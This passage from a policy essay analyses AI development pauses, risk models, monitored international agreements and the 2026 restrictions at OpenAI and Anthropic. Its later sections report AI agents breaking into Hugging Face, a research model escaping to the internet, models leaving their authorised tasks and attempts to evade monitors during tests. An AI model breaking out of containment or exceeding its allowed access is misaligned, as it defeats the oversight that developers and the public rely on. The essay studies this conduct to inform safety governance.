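| Three months | 0.6 | 0 |
| Two months | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| One month | 0.2 | −0.8 |

In the fourth row, the hold does more harm than good, because it avoids 0.4 points in its first two months but adds 0.8 points over the next four. In those four months, everyone uses the dangerous model, at 0.6 percent a month. Without the hold, users would have split evenly between the two models, at an average of 0.4 percent a month.

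An equally safe rival also reduces the benefits that society loses during the hold. If the first two months of the hold were worthwhile before, they still are, and the other four avoid no risk and deprive society of almost nothing.

The negative numbers depend on the assumption that the developer's release would draw people away from the more dangerous model. That is plausible for ordinary customers, so the numbers are plausible for the risk that a model acts against its users' wishes. But criminals would pick the model with weaker safeguards whether or not the safer one was on sale, so a hold that outlasts the developer's lead mostly has no effect on misuse, rather than increasing it.

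The problem in this example goes away if the hold ends on the day the rival releases, because the second column then applies whatever the rival's model is like. But this exit condition could also let the most reckless developer set everyone's release dates, so it makes sense only where the held developer's release would reduce the use of a worse model.

### How long a lead lasts

A country's lead in months differs from the number of months it can pause before its closest rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a preprint that extends Gan's model of AI development to two countries, takes both figures from the AI Futures Project. The group judges that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

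The second figure is larger because a follower learns from the leader. Gan splits the follower's progress into its own research, at speed a, and diffusion, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap G each month. While the leader stands still, the gap shrinks by a + δG a month, and the follower catches up after

ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

months, where G₀ is the gap when the leader stops.

If the initial gap is 100 points, a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up imply that the follower at first gains about 13 points a month from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. After six months it has covered 69 points. The last 31 points take another six months because less and less is left to copy.

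Diffusion therefore accounts for about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress, or 58 percent if the lead is eight months and 94 percent if it is four. Nobody has measured this share. If it is much smaller, the leader has little more time than its raw lead. But if the estimate is right, restraint by the leader also slows the follower. Daniel Kokotajlo now thinks it does, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the notes to a podcast interview with him. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since Chinese progress largely builds on American progress.

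A country can also lengthen its lead. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion, for instance through better security at AI companies, extends the leader's longest possible pause from 12 to 15.2 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5 months. This comparison doesn't show that security is the better investment, because the two reductions differ in size and Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost.

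### What one country can do alone

In the same model, a foreign rival changes the choice of domestic limits. If two countries race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent, compared with 75 percent for the leader alone. The middle column of the table assumes that the first country to reach the top level of capability ends the danger from the other, for example by blocking its programme. The last column assumes that the follower carries on regardless.

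| Limit on the leader only | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if the follower carries on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 percent | 99 percent |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29 percent | 94 percent |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 41 percent | 86 percent |
| Nine-month lag or similar | 87 percent | 97 percent |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97 percent | 99 percent |

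The risk ceiling and the lag lower the risk somewhat when there is no rival, but raise it when there is one, because they slow the leader late in the period and let the follower catch up when models are most dangerous. Minimum shares instead spread the delay over the whole period.

The difference between the columns matters more than the ranking within each. A year's pause looks excellent if the winner can make the loser's AI safe, but achieves little otherwise. Gan assumes the first case rather than deriving it. If that assumption is doubtful, getting safety methods to the follower matters more. If the follower's own safety research were as productive as the leader's, the 94 percent would fall to 62 percent. If the follower kept its original productivity but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, it would fall to 47 percent.

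Competition abroad also loosens the best domestic limit. Gan models all the companies in one country choosing a common share of computing power for capability research. With no foreign rival, the best share is 0.06 percent and the risk is 6 percent, but a foreign follower that raced would overtake them after about 14 months. When the model includes that follower, the best share rises to 2.5 percent, about forty times as much, and the risk rises to 57 percent.

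A pause can leave the leading country exposed even if it ends before the follower pulls ahead. After the full 12 months, the follower has caught up, and the leader has no time left to deal with a surprise. A government acting alone should therefore plan to end its pause well before then.

### Why a joint pause has a clock

If both countries pause, neither loses ground, so the pause can last longer, and most of the gain comes from the extra time. In Gan's model, a 12-month joint pause leaves a 27 percent risk, only slightly below the 29 percent from pausing alone, but a joint pause of 24 months leaves 7 percent and one of 36 months leaves 2.3 percent. These figures again assume that the first to finish ends the danger. Without that assumption, the 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 percent risk.

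Each country is still tempted to advance in secret. Gan gives each of them these payoffs, which he chose for illustration:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances

Without monitoring, advancing is better whatever the other side does, so both race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Monitoring changes this if it catches a cheat in time for the other country to restart, which means within the follower's catch-up time (12 months at the start). A country that cheats gets 1.0 if caught and 3.2 if not, so cheating is no better than complying once the chance of being caught reaches 32 percent (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5). Inspections that take an average of 31 months to find a violation are therefore sufficient, and they lower each country's payoff by 0.86.

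During the pause, both countries keep installing chips. The visible gap between their models stays the same, but the later a secret programme starts, the more computing power it has and the faster it closes the gap. Inspectors then have to work faster too, which costs more.

| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of pausing after that cost |
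|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by his calculation the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the agreement would last until month 10.9.

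An agreement between near equals is even harder. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement to start at the baseline cost. But if both sides promise to do the same safety research, and the same inspectors check that they do, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, which extends the limit to month 25.5.

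Gan's finding that the window for an agreement is shrinking is more reliable than the date he gives. No evidence supports the payoffs in his model, and computing power may grow more slowly than he assumes. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power has grown about 2.2-fold a year, compared with the fourfold growth in Gan's model. Slower growth would give an agreement more time.

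A 32 percent chance of detection deters a government that behaves as the model assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. Raising the chance to 90 percent at the start would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than cooperation is worth in the example.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. If racing carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating may do better to keep waiting than to join the race, and the rival knows this. Under the model's own risks, which are higher than those in the example, an agreement works only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race more survivable, to month 10.4.

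### Computing power that piles up

The main objection to the AI Futures Project's Plan A is the same accumulation of chips. In that scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and let it resume in 2040. Progress in algorithms slows from about 2030, but the world keeps building data centres.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares those data centres to flammable material piled inside a city while the fire is still outside. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress about five times faster. At that rate, runaway progress that would have lasted a year would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

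Those speeds are probably too high. A LessWrong reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some experiments take a fixed time no matter how many chips are available. If such waiting took up 5 percent of the year, the takeoff would still last about 32 days after a collapse in 2033 and 19 days after one in 2040. Gan also assumes a weaker effect, with a hundredfold increase in computing power speeding up research only tenfold. Under any of these assumptions, governments would still have much less time to react than without the deal.

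How much harm a failed pause deal could do depends on how dangerous AI would be without one. Davidson points out that if a fast takeoff is 99 percent likely to cause extinction anyway, making it faster changes little. But if the risk without a deal is 10 percent because limited computing power would have kept progress slow, a failed deal could be far worse than no deal.

The AI Futures Project anticipated the problem and proposes making the build-up reversible. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that each country would hold kill switches for the other's new chips, or the United States would build data centres in Mongolia and China would build them in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed. If the deal failed, both countries would be back roughly where they started.

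Forethought's essay gives three reasons for doubt. Inspectors might take days to notice a violation, and by then the takeoff could be over. The violator might have disabled the switches or be ready to defend its data centres. Davidson's biggest worry is the third, that the wronged country would choose not to respond. Destroying the violator's chips would mean losing its own, along with much of an economy that by then runs on AI. China would also end up weaker relative to America, because the chips that survive in storage would be split about ten to one in America's favour, compared with less than two to one under the deal.

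*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* adds that one country could use its power over the other's data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, China might gain from destroying everyone's chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did.

Davidson would rather stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly. His best argument is that this choice is easier to reverse, since governments can add data centres later but will be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones. But better algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and large models that reason in readable text may be safer than efficient ones that don't. He says he is unsure which approach is safer overall and still sympathises with Plan A.

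Others would go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive a collapsed deal. One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world without other advanced computing.

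A milder option is hardware that can run finished models but not train new ones. Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop "inference-only retrofit kits" that would do this. With them, customers could keep their services while the capacity to train stopped growing, which would slow Gan's clock. But a country that withdrew from the deal might be able to remove the kits, and AI systems doing research on the restricted chips could still design better algorithms and produce training data. The kits would also have to be installed in nearly every large data centre. That may be feasible, since according to the podcast notes, about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large sites that countries could declare.

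People sometimes argue against any pause because computing power would accumulate during it. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason to move fast in 2023 and later rushed to build far more hardware. His inconsistency doesn't refute the argument, but the argument supports limiting chips during a long pause at least as well as it supports having no pause. It hardly applies to a short pause, since at Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.2 times a year, computing power would grow by about 22 percent in three months.

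### One company, one country or an agreement

A company acting alone should rarely hold back a model for longer than its lead over its closest rival, at home or abroad. The exception is when the danger comes from the company's own copy, such as a model that might escape, because a rival's release doesn't make that copy any safer. Within its lead, the developer of the cyber-capable model should favour work that will still be useful after a rival catches up. For example, it should put repairing hospital networks ahead of improving its own safeguards, because the repairs protect against every such model, while the safeguards only protect against misuse of its own. It can also seek a small-scale agreement by asking other developers to pause with it.

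A country can be stricter than a single company because it binds all its companies at once, so none loses customers to a domestic rival. It can delay for at most the time its foreign follower needs to catch up, minus a margin. By current judgments, that is several months but less than a year. The country should use those months early and for safety research, and avoid rules that slow it most at the end.

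Only an agreement can justify a pause of several years, and the strictness of the pause should depend on what inspectors can find. A ban on selling a model is easy to check, because nobody can sell to millions of customers in secret. Bans on using the model inside a company or an army, or on training its successor, are much harder to check. The parties should review the pause on set dates and extend it only if monitoring has kept up with the growth in computing power. In Gan's example, inspectors would have to work about twice as fast by month 24 as at the start. If they couldn't, a planned restart or a limit on new chips would be safer than extending a pause that neither side could check.

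## How the limits of 2026 were set and lifted, and how to tell a wrong setting

The developer in the earlier examples is invented, but OpenAI and Anthropic faced similar choices in 2026. Early in August, a few weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI found signs that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be capable of serious cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing well on tasks) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

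OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers the restart of that run and the limits on Astra's release. By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That put Astra at the Critical level of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that ties a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs.

On September 20 another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the company had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably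 stay within its authorised tasks.

Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments. It later postponed pretraining, the first phase of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

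| Decision | Trigger | Activity restricted | Coverage | Duration | Exit condition | Published reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer training pause | Hugging Face break-in, early evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning | Latest models planned for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | Safeguards must stay ahead of capability |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | Same | One large training run | Future versions of Astra | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements in place | Smaller runs should first provide evidence |
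| Limited release of Astra | Critical cyber capability | Advanced cyber work | Everyone except a small group of testers | No end date | Wider access for defenders, with no stated test | Preventing misuse justifies some friction |
| OpenAI's September pause | Research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation, use with tools | Most capable models | 11 days | Attacks on its own defences, then repairs | Time to strengthen security |
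| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Public release | All customers | Open-ended | Company's judgment | The test results |
| Anthropic's summer halts | Followed break-ins by its models during evaluations | External cyber evaluations, higher-risk training | Anthropic's own work | Several weeks | Company's judgment | Better alignment and security |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No specific incident | Start of pretraining | Next frontier model | At least six weeks | Company's judgment | A higher standard of safety |

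Each restriction applied only to the company that imposed it, and five of the seven concerned work inside the company. The companies mostly lifted them after finishing a list of security tasks, without showing that the risk had fallen below a stated level.

OpenAI gave the most detail about the September restart. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in the widely used compression tool Brotli. OpenAI repaired the flaws and restarted. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out difficult ones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them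 it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but three weeks after the restart the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

The evidence for Astra's release was more quantitative. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Other safeguards would stop some of those attempts, but the figure helps explain why OpenAI also limited access instead of relying on refusals alone.

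In another test, Sol ran without its production safeguards and tried to break into the surrounding security systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra never tried to. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of trials. If there were 100, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

### What the companies published about costs

Neither company appears to have published a comparison of a restriction's cost with the risk it avoided. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and in a November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, it said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". It gave no figure for either. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts said the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face incident probably cost $4 million to $15 million, only a small part of the total.

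OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring it kept in place after the two-week pause uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If total computing power is fixed, that leaves about 17 percent less for the work itself (1 − 1/1.2). Over a year, this is equivalent to losing 61 days, more than four times the length of the pause. The length of OpenAI's pauses therefore understates how strict its restrictions were.

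*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that holding back Mythos from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

OpenAI could have published a rough comparison without much difficulty. Suppose the 11-day pause delayed every later model by 11 days, and those models will eventually be worth $10 billion a month to society, as in an earlier invented example. The pause then costs up to $3.7 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of one by at least 0.037 percentage points. OpenAI could have used its own estimates instead and said whether it thought the repairs lowered the probability by that much.

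### Changing commitments and legal powers

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back this promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave AI development to careless ones.

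Yet Anthropic slowed down twice later that year without waiting for an agreement with its rivals. In August, OpenAI was also rewriting its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Written commitments were therefore a poor guide to what either company would do. Someone who had read only Anthropic's February change would have expected less restraint than the company showed.

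In September, Amodei asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for "an extra year or two". The essay's second part announced a training delay of at least six weeks (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks is 6 to 12 percent of the time he had asked for. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes a lag of nine months, about twenty times as long as Anthropic's 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which would remove the disadvantage of waiting alone.

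Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining begins, and that the company kept releasing products throughout. The blog accepts that there was probably some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Rojas reports that Anthropic has also reassigned more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment. If outsiders could confirm the reassignment, it would be better evidence of a useful pause than the dates.

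Governments have firmer powers over sales than over training. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use this power against a release like Astra's. The power is much less suited to dangerous training runs or to agents that escape during tests, which led to most of the restrictions of 2026.

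### Signs that a limit is too loose

By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November, California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation is unproven, but either count of near misses would be a reason to reconsider a limit.

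A rising count of near misses can also mean that a company is monitoring more activity. Suppose a company monitors 40 percent of its agents' activity and finds 20 near misses, which suggests about 50 in total. If it then monitors 80 percent and finds 30, the estimated total has fallen to about 38, even though the reported number has risen. Reviewers should therefore ask for the number of near misses per monitored task, so that a company doesn't look worse for improving its monitoring.

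It would be worrying if a developer failed its own test, rewrote the test or the pass mark, and released the model on the original date. OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-6.1 Astra, giving up a planned release because of the test results.

A fixed end date is a weaker sign that a limit is set wrong. Anthropic's 14-day wait ends whether or not anyone has learned anything, but a fixed wait can make sense when testers know how long their tests take, and it can keep a temporary pause from becoming permanent. The limit is too loose if the date arrives and the developer goes ahead with important tests unfinished.

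### Signs that a limit is too strict

During the September pause, OpenAI's agents kept finding flaws that mattered, so the time was well spent. A team that finds nothing new for several weeks has either made the model safe or run out of good ideas for testing it. Outsiders can check which by planting ten weaknesses in the system without telling the team. If the team finds nine of them and nothing else, few similar weaknesses probably remain, and the limit can be looser. If it finds only two, the lack of other findings is weak evidence of safety, and better tests would help more than another month.

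Users may also move to less safe suppliers. The developer of the cyber-capable model could ask the hospitals it refused what they use now. If many have switched to a model with weaker safeguards, the estimate of the risk avoided is too high. Some users would also switch because safeguards interrupt their work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A developer can measure this by having people review a random sample of stopped tasks and count the harmless ones.

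Harm from lost services is the hardest sign to detect. A patient who would have benefited from a withheld model doesn't know it, and neither does the doctor. Economists needed several years of data to find the harm from even a much larger precaution.

### What Japan's nuclear shutdown cost

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its nuclear power stations. Power companies replaced them with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) studied whether the higher prices caused deaths. They compared regions, since prices rose much more in those that had depended more on nuclear power. They first estimated how much less electricity people used when prices rose, and then tested whether more people died in cold weather.

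Economists found that higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, where 28 percent of the population lived. If the rest of the country was affected equally, the total would be around 4,600. The evacuation after the accident caused an estimated 1,232 deaths. The economists conclude that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident did.

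That conclusion doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because the deaths also have to be weighed against the future accidents the shutdown might have prevented. If another accident would have killed 10,000 people, the shutdown would have had to lower its probability over those years by about 13 percentage points to offset the 1,280 deaths alone. Few people would put the danger that high. Counting deaths from the extra air pollution, which the estimate leaves out, would strengthen the case against the shutdown.

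For AI, the study's method is at least as useful as its result. The economists could measure the harm only because the shutdown affected some regions more than others. If every customer loses a model on the same day, there is no comparison group. A developer that opens access to a random sample of hospitals can compare their results with those of hospitals still waiting. It can then use the same stage to look for danger and to measure the benefits lost by waiting.

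### Balancing wrong releases against wrong holds

Drug regulators face the same two errors as the developer, since they can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. American regulators usually allow at most a 2.5 percent chance of approving an ineffective drug on the evidence of one trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the trial size and approval threshold that would minimize expected harm to patients for each of 25 of the most lethal diseases. They estimated the harm from each error using data on the burden of disease in the United States.

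The usual threshold was much too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had no good treatment. The best threshold for that disease was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, around ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer the usual threshold was too loose, and the best one was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent.

The developer can choose the pass mark of a safety test in the same way. In this invented example, the model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. A lenient pass mark releases 30 percent of dangerous models and holds back 5 percent of safe ones. A medium mark releases 10 percent of dangerous models and holds back 25 percent of safe ones, and a strict mark releases 5 percent and holds back 60 percent. The table shows the expected cost in billions of dollars.

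| Cost of each error | Lenient | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong release $200 billion, wrong hold $12 billion | 6.5 | **4.7** | 7.5 |
| Wrong release $200 billion, wrong hold $1.2 billion | 6.1 | 2.3 | **1.6** |
| Wrong release $20 billion, wrong hold $12 billion | **1.1** | 2.9 | 6.6 |

The second row could describe a model whose users have a good substitute, and the third could describe one that can do only limited harm. A single pass mark would be wrong for at least two of the three models.

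The drug study doesn't support loose limits for AI in general. Patients with pancreatic cancer can accept a doubtful drug because they have little to lose and bear the side effects themselves. A dangerous AI model also endangers people who never use it, most of whom have much to lose. Regulators have reviewed enough drugs to estimate how often trials give wrong results, but nobody knows the error rates of safety tests for catastrophic AI risk.

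### A review procedure

Many companies already plan for some of what a review needs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, internal and external oversight, and a process for updating the policy. A procedure for the cyber-capable model could build on these elements.

Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reconsiders its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, as it committed to do under EU rules. That is too slow for a limit on deployment. If a setting can become wrong at any time, a wrong setting lasts three months on average with six-monthly reviews and two weeks with monthly ones. If a needless hold costs $4 billion a month, the difference is $10 billion. The developer should review the limit every month, and again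 within days of a serious incident. If a review can't reach a decision, the limit should stay in place for one more month, but whoever extends it should publish the reasons.

Before each loosening of the limits, the developer should write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as a goal for now because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. In the safety case, the developer should report the number of trials behind each test result, the number of near misses per monitored task, and whether outsiders have checked the repairs. The developer should also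 estimate the benefits lost since the last review, an estimate the companies left out in 2026.

At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. So the leadership rules on restrictions that cost its own company money. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, access to internal models, code and training data. This should improve the evidence, but OpenAI chose the evaluators and still decides when to proceed.

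A better division of authority would let the developer tighten a limit immediately without approval, but require outside assessors to agree before it loosens one. A regulator would settle disputes. Loosening should be harder because a release can be impossible to undo. But people will blame the assessors more for a disaster than for a delayed cure, so the assessors should have to publish their estimate of what people lose while the limit stays in place.

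Tightening also has to be fast. In August, OpenAI aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem. The staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a newer system that stops research models within 35 seconds of a command. Almost all of the delay therefore comes from recognising the problem and deciding what to do. A company that detects problems faster could safely allow wider access.

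*What changes the limit.* The developer should announce the triggers before access begins. These would suit the stage in which only selected hospitals and security firms have the model:

| Finding at the review | Change |
|---|---|
| Five near misses in a month when two were expected | Return to the previous stage and investigate |
| The model fails a test it had to pass before release | Suspend the uses affected until outsiders confirm a fix |
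| Assessors confirm the repairs, and the team finds most planted weaknesses but no serious new ones | Move to the next stage |
| A rival sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards | Recalculate the risk avoided, and usually loosen |
| Hospitals without access have measurably worse results | Admit more hospitals first, keeping other limits |

Five or more near misses would occur by chance in about 5 percent of months, so a trigger of five will sometimes tighten the limit needlessly. A trigger of eight would do so in about one month in 900, but it would miss many real increases. The developer can choose between them as it chose the pass mark, by comparing the harm from a missed warning with the benefits lost to an unnecessary month at the earlier stage.
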